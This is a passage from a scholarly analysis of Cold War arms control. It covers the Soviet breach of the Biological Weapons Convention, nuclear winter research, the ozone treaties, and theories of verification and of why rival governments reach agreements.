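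The secrecy lasted into the debate over whether to destroy the remaining smallpox virus. Lev Sandakhchiev directed Vector, a virology institute that had belonged to Biopreparat. After the Cold War, he argued in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* against destroying the stocks held for research. He wrote that there were many technical reasons to consider smallpox an unlikely weapon, and that Russia's civilian scientists shared the values of scientists elsewhere.

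### Yeltsin's admission

Western governments learned the scale of the program only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. The first was Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. Washington and London raised his account with Gorbachev privately but did not publicize it, apparently to avoid weakening Gorbachev while relations were improving so quickly.

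In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. In April he banned further offensive work. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB had acknowledged that military work caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the Communist Party's chief in the city. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to one another's biological facilities, but the arrangement broke down within a few years without giving Western visitors access to Russia's military laboratories.

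Russia later resumed its official denials, the Bangor Daily News reports. According to CISSM's summary, no outsider knows when the program ended or whether it ended completely.

### A partial success and a failure

Sears listed the convention among his partial successes, but he also made it one of the three long case studies in a dissertation about failure. The treaty partly succeeded because the great powers publicly agreed that nobody should have these weapons. They did so when their nuclear forces were roughly equal, as his theory would predict. But Sears defined failure as a response too weak to reduce or neutralize the danger. By that standard the treaty failed, because the Soviet program grew for more than a decade after governments signed it. Belfield, in *Nathan Sears*, adds that the Soviet program was the only biological weapons program whose capacity came close to that of nuclear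 weapons.

Soviet leaders publicly endorsed the idea that biological weapons threatened humanity while secretly preparing to get ahead of the United States. The American record is more mixed. Nixon spoke of global epidemics, but in his memorandum Kissinger presented the treaty as a way to bind other countries to a choice that had required the United States to give up little. Great-power consensus in Sears's sense was therefore much weaker than the unanimous vote at the United Nations suggested.

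The convention also gives some support to Dodge and others who doubt that agreements restrain hostile governments. But the Soviet Union began this program during détente, so the hostility that returned later cannot explain why it cheated.

### Whether détente weakened the treaty

Sims argues that the wish for better relations made the treaty worse. In his view, Nixon and especially Kissinger wanted to finish almost any convention quickly to clear the way for the strategic arms agreements of May 1972. Between April and August 1971, American and Soviet negotiators removed much of what Britain had proposed, including an explicit ban on using the weapons, a mention of research, and a role for the UN secretary-general in investigating some complaints. At first no other Western government would cosponsor the American draft. Beard also blames Cold War compromises among the great powers for leaving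 the convention "fundamentally flawed" (*The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes*, 2007).

This argument explains the haste better than it explains the absence of inspectors. Kissinger did not mention the strategic arms talks in his memorandum, though he may have had them in mind. The reason he gave for accepting a weak treaty was that neither superpower would tolerate the inspections a strong one required. The Soviet Union had rejected inspectors on its soil when relations were much worse, so a tougher American position in 1971 would more likely have produced no treaty than a verified one.

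Détente may still have led Washington to give up smaller protections too easily. An investigation by the secretary-general, or a veto-free first stage in the Security Council, could have put more pressure on Moscow after Sverdlovsk to open the site or explain why it would not, though neither would have uncovered Biopreparat in 1973.

Two later attempts to strengthen the treaty also failed when relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly good. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons, which Smithson takes as proof that inspections can work. Sims recounts that the American delegation to a 1991 review conference kept a Swedish diplomat from briefing other governments on what the inspectors had learned so far. The Americans considered the inspections a punishment for a defeated aggressor, with no wider relevance. They had a point,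 because no great power would willingly give inspectors the powers they had in Iraq.

In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention. By then American objections to the proposed system were the main obstacle. Dando and Whitby (2025) report that Donald Mahley, the American ambassador who announced the decision, later called the Chemical Weapons Convention an "albatross" around the talks because so many Western delegations used it as their model. On his account, a complicated situation within the American government also contributed to the failure.

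### Signing a treaty and keeping it

Good relations can make a government more reluctant to cheat, but only if others might find out. Suppose secret weapons are worth G to the government, it would lose C if exposed, and other countries have a probability d of proving the violation. The government expects to gain from cheating when d is less than G/C. If G is 10 and C is 50, that means a chance of exposure below 20 percent. Détente might raise C to 100 by giving the government trade and other agreements to lose, and the threshold would fall to 10 percent.

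With no inspectors and a 5 percent chance of exposure, the government cheats whether relations are good or bad. If modest inspections raise the chance to 15 percent, it cheats when relations are bad and complies when they are good. Better relations and verification can therefore reinforce each other. Détente could also make the weapons less attractive by lowering G, but in the early 1970s any such effect was too small to stop the Soviet program.

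The arms agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972 are roughly comparable to the convention because the same governments signed them within weeks of it. Satellites could count missile silos and see large radars. The Soviet Union broke the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites found it in 1983. In 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The Soviet biological weapons program was much larger, yet it stayed mostly hidden for nearly two decades.

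Détente probably helped get the Biological Weapons Convention signed, but the treaty had no means of verification, which made it much easier for the Soviet Union to break. A government that has no use for a weapon may keep its promise without inspectors. The United States had decided to give up its biological weapons before the treaty existed, whereas the Soviet leadership wanted more of them and had little reason to expect to be caught.

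## Nuclear winter and the ozone layer, 1983–1987

In October 1983 American scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the planet. US–Soviet relations were then at their worst since 1962. Of the dangers in the seven cases, people most plainly described this one as a threat to all humanity. Two years later Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. Between 1985 and 1987 their governments also joined two agreements to protect the ozone layer, whose depletion was unrelated to their rivalry. Sears counted both issues as partial successes.

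### The autumn of 1983

In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. On September 26 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false. In early November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in Central Europe on alert. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack. On November 23, as new American missiles reached West Germany, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on such weapons.

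The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report, a documentary organization, that people feared the period was the most dangerous since the Cuban missile crisis. The astronomer Carl Sagan published the nuclear winter warning in a popular magazine on October 30, about a week before Able Archer.

### Smoke in the stratosphere

The idea that a nuclear war might kill everyone predates the 1980s. In 1958 Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security aide, wrote to the president that such a war might extinguish life on the planet (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026, *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War*). But until the 1980s, scientists studying the effects of nuclear war mostly looked at fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer.

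Research on smoke grew out of research on ozone. The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen had shown that nitrogen oxides help regulate ozone in the stratosphere. According to the article *Nuclear winter*, his work appeared at the height of an American dispute over supersonic airliners. In 1982 the Swedish journal *Ambio* asked him to write about nuclear war and the atmosphere. He and the American chemist John Birks realized that burning forests would produce enough smoke to block sunlight, but they did not calculate how temperatures would change.

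Richard Turco, Sagan and three colleagues made that calculation in 1983 and added the sootier smoke of burning cities. In their theory, the heat of the fires lifts black soot, some of it into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. The soot then spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reports that their main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons, would lower land temperatures to about −20°C within a month. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a companion paper on the biological effects as warning that human extinction "cannot be excluded."

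In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran the first three-dimensional simulation of nuclear winter. Robock, Xia and colleagues report in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (2023) that the two men assumed 150 million tons of smoke, roughly what a third of the American and Soviet arsenals would have produced. They found temperatures far below freezing over land. Their model had only two atmospheric layers, and it was based on an American one, so it was not a fully independent check. The Pentagon later complained that the Soviets had merely repeated American technical analysis and used it for propaganda.

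Soviet scientists took part in the Washington conference that publicized the theory, some of them by satellite from Moscow. On December 8, two weeks after the Soviet walkout, scientists from both countries sat on a panel in the US Senate. In an international assessment published in 1985, about 300 scientists from some 30 countries warned that famine could kill more people than the bombs. Scientists therefore reached broad agreement on the danger while their governments were barely negotiating.

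### Forty years of revision

Critics objected that Turco's group had treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column and had dealt crudely with rain, which removes smoke. Better models in the 1980s often produced less cooling, though most still found serious global effects. Research nearly stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when scientists began to study a war between India and Pakistan. Scouras and colleagues' review covers the main estimates:

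| Study | War or smoke assumed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Turco's group, 1983 | A US–Soviet war of 5,000 megatons | Land temperatures of about −20°C after a month |
| Improved models, early 1990s | A large US–Soviet war | Land cools by 10 to 20°C on average |
| Robock's group, 2007 | 150 million tons of smoke | The world cools by 7 to 8°C on average, for years |
| Robock's group, 2007 | An India–Pakistan war | The world cools by about 1.25°C on average, for years |
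| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2018 | The same India–Pakistan war | Modest effects for a few years, and no nuclear winter |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2020 | The same India–Pakistan war | More cooling than Los Alamos found, but shorter than in other studies |

The land and global figures are not directly comparable because land cools faster than the oceans. The dispute with Los Alamos is mostly about how much burnable material a city contains and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm strong enough to lift soot into the stratosphere. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) counts fires and smoke among the largest uncertainties and notes that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's arsenals contain.

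Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university researchers usually find severe cooling, while researchers at the laboratories that design American weapons tend to be more doubtful. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their researchers' judgment, but considers neither side politically neutral.

In the most recent famine estimates, Robock, Xia and Mian calculate that about six billion people could starve after a US–Russian war that put 150 million tons of smoke into the stratosphere. They assume that international trade stops, and they do not include losses of fertilizer, transport or labor. A United Nations panel will report on the subject in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

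### A danger to the attacker

Sagan concluded from the theory that even if one superpower destroyed all the other's missiles in a surprise attack, smoke from the attacker's own bombs could ruin its harvests. According to Ross, scientists who accept this argument call the danger "self-assured destruction."

The earlier calculation about surprise attack shows why this might matter. On a scale from 0 for peace to −100 for being struck first, a government that valued striking first at −30 would strike if it thought the other side was more than 30 percent likely to attack. If nuclear winter lowered that value to −95, the threshold would rise to 95 percent. A government that gave the theory a 50 percent chance of being right would value striking first at −62.5, so its threshold would be 62.5 percent. Even an uncertain theory can therefore make a surprise attack less tempting, without requiring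 either side to trust the other.

But this also means that a government can accept the theory without wanting an agreement. In 1985 the Defense Department told Congress that the possible climate effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war. It argued that the United States could not relax its deterrent, because nobody knew whether fear of a nuclear winter would restrain Soviet leaders in a crisis. This resembles what Uchaev and Kvartalnov call "eternalizing" a threat. Officials accepted that the danger might exist and treated it as another reason to continue the existing policy.

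Sagan wanted deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. The superpowers then had about 60,000 warheads, and he estimated that the world could have between 500 and 2,000 without risking a nuclear winter.

### What Reagan and Gorbachev said

Asked about the effects of nuclear war in a February 1985 interview with *The New York Times*, Reagan said that scientists thought "we would wipe out the earth as we know it." He recalled the summer snow that followed a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century and said of nuclear winter, "It's possible." In the same interview, he said there was no question that the United States was militarily behind the Soviet Union (Reagan Library, 1985). He thus accepted both of the competing accounts of danger in Sears's theory, one of a threat to humanity and the other of a threat to the nation. He used nuclear winter to argue for his missile shield, which Moscow strongly opposed.

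The Soviet government officially held that scientists had proved nuclear winter would be disastrous for all humankind. Leon Gouré, an American specialist on Soviet civil defense, told Congress in 1984 that Soviet sources concluded only that Washington should accept Moscow's arms proposals. He saw no sign that the theory had changed Soviet military plans. The government also disliked its own citizens making the argument, and it tried Vladimir Brodsky, a member of an independent peace group that publicized nuclear winter, for "aggravated hooliganism," as Knoblauch (2014) recounts in a review of the historian Paul Rubinson's work.

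Gorbachev took office in March 1985 and met Reagan in Geneva that November, at the first US–Soviet summit in more than six years. In their joint statement of November 21, they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1985). They also promised not to seek military superiority and to speed up arms talks.

Gorbachev said in 2000 that the American and Soviet models had been "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality." This is the best direct evidence that the theory influenced a leader. But he said it fifteen years after the summit, when he was running an environmental organization.

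### How much the science mattered

Robock and colleagues credit nuclear winter research with helping to end the arms race. Several of them did that research and say they are proud of their role, so they are not neutral judges. Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that the research had a significant effect on arms policy.

The central phrase of the joint statement is weak evidence for the theory's influence, because Reagan had used it in a radio address in April 1982, eighteen months before Sagan's warning. The later cuts do not follow Sagan's reasoning closely either. The December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles affected only about 4 percent of the two countries' warheads. The 1991 strategic arms treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, a combined limit at least six times Sagan's highest estimate of a safe number. Leaders who mainly feared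 a nuclear winter would presumably have sought deeper cuts, though they might have seen the treaties as first steps.

There is better evidence on the American side that fear of accidental war was a motive. Reagan wrote in his diary in October 1983 that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed." He later wrote that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders genuinely feared an American attack. In January 1984 he said in a televised speech that the two countries' most important common interest was avoiding war. He was also seeking reelection and believed his military buildup had strengthened his position, so fear was not his only reason for speaking more gently. In January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took office, the two governments agreed to begin new arms talks.

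Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives much of the credit to critics of the arms race, drawing partly on interviews with Reagan-era officials. His explanation partly overlaps with the one about nuclear winter, since Sagan was one of those critics and gave them a new argument. Sagan warned tens of millions of viewers about nuclear winter in a discussion that ABC broadcast right after *The Day After*.

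Economic strain gave Soviet leaders a reason to want to spend less on the military. But the strain had been growing for years, and Gorbachev's two predecessors had not responded by reconciling with Washington. Oil prices, on which Soviet export earnings depended heavily, collapsed only in 1986, after the Geneva summit. The economy therefore explains the pressure on Gorbachev better than it explains his choices. In the 1987 treaty he agreed to destroy 1,846 Soviet missiles while the United States destroyed 846, and he let American inspectors onto Soviet territory, which Khrushchev had refused.

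Gorbachev's arrival best explains the change in Soviet policy. His predecessors had access to the same nuclear winter research for more than a year and used it mostly as propaganda. Gorbachev was more receptive, and one of his advisers was Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had joined the December 1983 panel in Washington. Knoblauch suggests that the theory may have given Gorbachev another reason to reduce military commitments, which he already wanted to do. The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim, though a record of Soviet leaders discussing nuclear winter before the Geneva summit would strengthen the case for its influence.

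### A hole over Antarctica

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, and nuclear war could damage it. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century. But the threat to the ozone layer that governments addressed in the 1980s came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans.

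In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained that CFCs break down only in the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light releases their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in another reaction, and repeats the cycle, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

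Governments began negotiating an ozone convention in January 1982 and signed it in Vienna on March 22, 1985. The talks ran through the worst years of renewed confrontation, and both superpowers signed eleven days after Gorbachev took office. The convention committed them to little more than research and sharing information. The sharpest dispute was between Western governments. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted every country to ban CFC spray cans, as the United States had already done. The European Community, which had plenty of spare production capacity, wanted a limit on capacity instead.

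Two months later British scientists reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Halley Bay, in Antarctica, had fallen by more than a third. Britain had founded the station for the International Geophysical Year, the same program that led to the Antarctic Treaty. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the loss. The decisive measurements came from research flights in August and September 1987, and scientists announced the results two weeks after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16.

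### Five-year plans and cheap substitutes

The protocol required industrial countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then cut it in half by the end of the 1990s. Poorer countries had ten more years. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

Soviet delegates objected that their five-year plan for 1986–1990 already provided for new CFC plants. The other governments agreed that a country could add the output of new plants to its 1986 level if the plants were under construction or contract before the signing, were already included in national legislation, and were finished by the end of 1990. The country's yearly consumption still could not exceed half a kilogram per person. With about 280 million people, the Soviet Union could use at most about 140,000 tons a year, when the world was making roughly a million. This small exception made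 it easier for Moscow to join, and it signed on December 29, three weeks after the missile treaty.

Replacing CFCs was affordable. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. CFCs accounted for only a small part of its sales. The US Environmental Protection Agency later estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion if the United States had made the same cuts alone, so the country would have gained even if no other had kept its promises. The question of who should go first, which had been a problem in 1946, therefore hardly arose.

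Warmer relations may have made the Soviet concession easier to arrange, but the treaty probably did not need them. The protocol could enter into force once eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and the Western countries and Japan could meet that condition without the Soviet Union. A Soviet refusal would have weakened the agreement but not prevented it. Hostility has not stopped later work under the treaty either. China joined an amendment on climate-warming coolants in 2021 and the United States joined in 2022, when relations between them were very poor. In the 1990s, when Russia was on good terms with the West, it missed its deadline for ending CFC production, mainly because its economy had collapsed.

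Like the smallpox campaign, the ozone treaties dealt with a worldwide danger through ordinary policy. Officials talked about cancer, cataracts and damaged crops, but seldom about human survival. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether rivals need détente before they can act on a threat to humanity.

### Fear first, cuts later

The nuclear case does bear on that question, and the order of events is fairly clear. A widespread sense of common danger appeared in 1983, while US-Soviet relations were still getting worse. Reagan's language softened in January 1984, arms talks resumed in March 1985, and the joint statement followed that November. The first treaty to eliminate missiles came only in December 1987, after two more years of improving relations. Payne's sequence, in which relations improve before states cooperate, fits the treaty, but it leaves out what helped improve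 relations, which in this case included fear of nuclear war.

A risky agreement can require both fear and détente, because fear raises the gain from the agreement and détente lowers the possible loss. In the 1946 example, a government with 20 to gain and 80 to lose had to be 80 percent sure that its rival would carry out its part. Suppose each government is only 40 percent sure. If fear of war raises the gain to 80, each must still be 50 percent sure, so they don't agree. The same is true if détente instead lowers the possible loss to 20. With both changes, each needs to be only 20 percent sure, and they can agree.

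A joint declaration does not make either side more vulnerable, so fear alone may be enough to produce one. Tensions had eased somewhat before the Geneva statement, but only for several months, and the two governments were still far apart on missile defense and Afghanistan. The 1987 treaty required much more, including unequal cuts and foreign inspectors. The test ban of 1963 had required neither, which helps explain why Kennedy and Khrushchev could sign it after tensions had eased for only a few weeks.

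## What separates the agreements from the failures

The superpowers reached agreements in both tense and calm years, so the state of their relations does not by itself separate the successes from the failures. The table compares the seven cases on points that might separate them. The last case has two rows because nuclear war and the ozone layer were very different problems.

| Case | Relations at the decision | Threat as the governments saw it | Cost relative to the rival | Verification | Order of events | Durability |
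|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Worsening quickly | A danger to everyone in public, but in private mostly the rival's power | High for both | International ownership and inspectors | Relations soured during the talks | No agreement |
| Antarctica, 1959 | Tense when Moscow accepted the main terms, better at the signing | Quarrels over territory and possible enemy bases | Very low | Free access for each other's observers | Main terms first, then the thaw | Still in force |
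| Smallpox, 1958–1966 | Hostile, with working contacts | A deadly disease that was expensive to keep out | Almost none | Visible cases, mostly in other countries | Main decisions came before détente | Eradication has lasted |
| Test ban, 1963 | A thaw of a few weeks | Fallout in public, an arms race and the spread of the bomb in private | Moderate and fairly even | Each side's own instruments | Treaty and thaw came together | The three signatories have kept to it |
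| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1966–1968 | Poor over Vietnam, calmer in Europe | More nuclear-armed countries, especially West Germany | Low, since other countries gave up most | Inspectors in non-nuclear countries | Main articles came before détente | Still in force |
| Biological weapons, 1971–1972 | Détente | Epidemics in public, but Moscow privately wanted the weapons | Low for Washington, high for Moscow if it complied | None | Détente first | In force, but the Soviet Union broke it |
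| Nuclear war, 1985–1987 | Months of easing before the joint statement, years before the missile treaty | A danger to all humanity, alongside fear of the rival | None for the statement, larger cuts for Moscow in the treaty | Inspectors on both sides' territory, for the treaty only | Fear, then easing, then the treaty | The United States left the treaty in 2019 |
| Ozone layer, 1985–1987 | Improving, after talks that began in bad years | Damage to health and crops | Very low | Reported production and trade | Talks began before the easing | In force and stricter |

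Agreements lasted when neither side gave up much relative to its rival and violations were easy to notice. These two conditions distinguish the agreements from the failures better than the state of relations does. The Biological Weapons Convention had much better political conditions than the test ban, but it required Moscow to give up weapons it wanted and provided no way to check compliance.

The contrast between 1946 and 1987 is the best evidence that cooperation requires détente. Both attempts asked the superpowers to give up something of military value and admit foreign inspectors, and the 1987 attempt succeeded after two years of clearly improving relations. But other changes could also explain that success. By 1987 both sides had satellites and roughly equal nuclear forces, and the Soviet leader wanted to spend less on weapons.

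### Three readings of stable relations

The cases weaken Sears's reading of "stable" as a description of the balance of power. Washington and Moscow agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty while Soviet missile forces were catching up, and on the 1987 missile treaty while Soviet power was declining. However, neither treaty covered most of the superpowers' own forces, so a shifting balance may still make it harder to limit the weapons on which that balance depends.

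Political détente is clearly not necessary for rivals to cooperate against a common danger. The superpowers' commitments on smallpox, the main terms on Antarctica, the test ban and the central articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all came before any sustained easing of tensions. Defenders of the claim that détente is required can reply that it covers only threats to all humanity, and there is little evidence that fear for human survival drove both governments in any of these cases. But the same standard also excludes the Biological Weapons Convention and the ozone treaties, which leaves very few agreements that the claim could explain.

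The joint statement of November 1985 comes closest to refuting the strict claim that cooperation requires détente, but it did not oblige either government to give anything up. In these cases, neither superpower both destroyed weapons it valued and opened its own territory to inspectors until relations had been improving for years. This fits a narrower version of the claim, but one success and one failure are too few to show that it is a rule.

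All the agreements in the table fit the most modest reading, in which governments need only be out of acute crisis and able to talk, but the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis does not. On October 28, 1962, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. The two leaders made this bargain during an acute crisis, to avoid a nuclear war, so governments don't need calm to reach an agreement that ends the crisis itself. They still need a way to talk, since Kennedy and Khrushchev relied on letters and on private meetings between Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, and the Soviet ambassador.

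### The agreements that tension blocked

Famous successes can show that cooperation is possible, but they don't reliably show how often it happens. Suppose rivals attempt 40 agreements in tense years and complete 4, then attempt 10 in calm years and complete 5. A historian who studied only the nine successes might conclude that tension hardly matters, even though attempts in calm years were five times as likely to succeed. Only one of the seven cases is an outright failure to agree, so the blocked agreements need attention too.

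By the spring of 1960, test ban negotiators had agreed in outline to prohibit everything except small underground explosions. They left the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on the small tests for the leaders to settle in Paris that May. After Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower would say only that the flights had stopped, and the summit collapsed before the leaders could discuss a treaty. They might have failed to agree anyway, because in July the two sides were still 17 inspections a year apart.

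In June 1979, Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which would have limited each side to 2,250 strategic missile launchers and bombers. The treaty was already in trouble in the US Senate before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. To win votes, Carter had approved a new missile, the MX, and promised higher military spending. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps et al., 2018) describes this as a pattern among dovish presidents, who partly offset a treaty's cuts with increases in weapons it does not cover. Because of the invasion, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to postpone its vote, which never took place. Both governments still largely observed the treaty's limits until 1986.

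In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States over an unrelated dispute. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had arrived in Taiwan three days earlier. China also suspended cooperation on drugs, crime and migration, and canceled three sets of military talks. A year earlier Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, had told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert.

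In Wang's remark, a rival government made the claim about stable relations itself, but the remark was also a bargaining position. Washington had made clear how much it wanted the talks, so Beijing could punish it by withholding them. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks that November, and a year later their governments issued a joint climate statement, although they had not settled anything about Taiwan.

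COVID-19 worsened relations between the United States and China even though it was killing people in both countries. Officials in each country blamed the other for the outbreak. In 2020 the UN Security Council did not call for a worldwide ceasefire until July because the two countries disagreed over whether the resolution should mention the WHO. That month the United States gave notice that it would leave the WHO, a decision Biden later reversed. In July 2021 China rejected the organization's plan for further research into the origin of the virus. Smallpox was an ancient disease that neither superpower could blame on the other, but COVID-19 was new, and even scientific research into its origin amounted to an accusation.

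New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. It had survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, and the two governments had extended it for five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Moscow said it would still respect the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Perry World House (2026), a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles to extending the treaty again: the war in Ukraine, and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough now that China was expanding its own. The war fits the argument about political relations, while the Chinese buildup fits Sears's argument because a third power was changing the balance behind the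 treaty.

Tension often delayed agreements rather than preventing them. The test ban came three years after the Paris summit collapsed, and the joint climate statement came fifteen months after Beijing suspended climate talks. After signing SALT II in 1979, the superpowers did not sign a treaty reducing their strategic forces until 1991.

Attempts also fail when relations are good. Uchaev and Kvartalnov count the climate diplomacy of 1987–1992 as a failure, although Washington and Moscow were then on better terms than at any time since 1945. Friendlier governments may also feel less need for treaties. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many strong supporters of binding arms control turned in the 1990s to voluntary transparency and joint projects for reducing nuclear dangers, which they expected to work faster. Counting only treaties therefore understates how much governments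 cooperate when relations are good.

### Inspections that expose too much

Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a government could prove its compliance by allowing inspections. The difficulty, they argue, is that inspectors also see things that would help the rival in a war, a problem they call the trade-off between transparency and security.

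In their model, one government can try to arm in secret. Suppose each attempt has a probability λ of succeeding within a given period, costs k and would gain the government G. Its rival notices an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, and a successful one soon becomes obvious. The rival rewards compliance with benefits worth S, which the government loses if it is found out. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, the government complies if

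(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 4. If an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, the rival must be able to notice at least 75 percent of unsuccessful attempts. If the weapon takes longer to build and the chance is 10 percent, noticing 22 percent of them is enough. This is one reason warships are easier to limit than weapons a country can build quickly and in small workshops.

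Monitoring also has an upper limit. As inspectors see more, their government learns more about its rival's other forces, and at some point it would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the agreement. If that point came at 50 percent in the example, the two sides could agree to limit the slow weapon but not the fast one. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, an agreement would always be possible, no matter how strong the temptation to cheat or how little the two governments trusted each other.

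They test the theory on negotiations with Iraq, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the security office that protected him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

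Between the wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards, but could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Britain refused the inspections such limits would have required, partly because inspectors would have discovered what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard." If France had learned how few supplies Britain held, it would have had less faith in the British promise to defend it.

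In the Cold War, similar negotiations had different results. Talks on freezing the number of strategic missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos much easier to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for intermediate-range missiles, then realized it could not accept them at its own factories. For the 1987 treaty, American officials devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were using secrecy mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

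The theory accounts well for the table's verification column. It is consistent even with the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed although nobody could verify compliance. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal exists only if the government actually refrains from arming, and the Soviet Union did not. The model is therefore better at predicting whether governments will comply with an agreement than whether they will sign one.

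Tension could affect both sides of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, though they do not measure it. Inspections endangered Saddam mainly because the inspectors' most powerful backer wanted him out of power. Both the design of inspections and US–Soviet relations improved between 1983 and 1987, so we cannot tell from the missile treaty alone which mattered more.

### When enemies reach agreements

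Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. She explains their timing by political upheaval inside a rival country, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest. These events make other governments less sure of their judgments about the rival. A government that had relied on an informal understanding may now want it in writing, with light monitoring. If it had expected the rival to cheat, it may now think compliance likely enough to risk an agreement, provided it includes intrusive inspections.

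The earlier example of two governments deciding whether to disarm shows how this second path works. With 20 to gain and 80 to lose, a government had to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival would comply. Suppose inspections reduce the possible loss to 5 and, because they are costly, the gain to 15. The threshold falls to 25 percent. A government that is only 10 percent sure still refuses. If a change of leader in the rival country raises its estimate to 40 percent, the government still thinks its rival will probably cheat, but it accepts an agreement with inspections. It would refuse one without them.

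Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, which has the same title, tests the argument on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. She found that leadership changes and unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences. Prior relations affected what kind of monitoring the governments chose. These findings are good evidence that rivals do not need to trust each other first, but they do not isolate the effect of tension, because a new leader can bring both uncertainty and a thaw, as Gorbachev did. The chapter on the 1987 missile treaty in Vaynman's book is titled "Agreement at the Height of Tension," which describes the start of those negotiations better than the end.

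The theory also describes an average tendency, so there can be exceptions. Neither superpower had a new leader when they agreed on the test ban in the summer of 1963, and Truman's becoming president in 1945 did not lead to international control of atomic energy.

### Measuring tension

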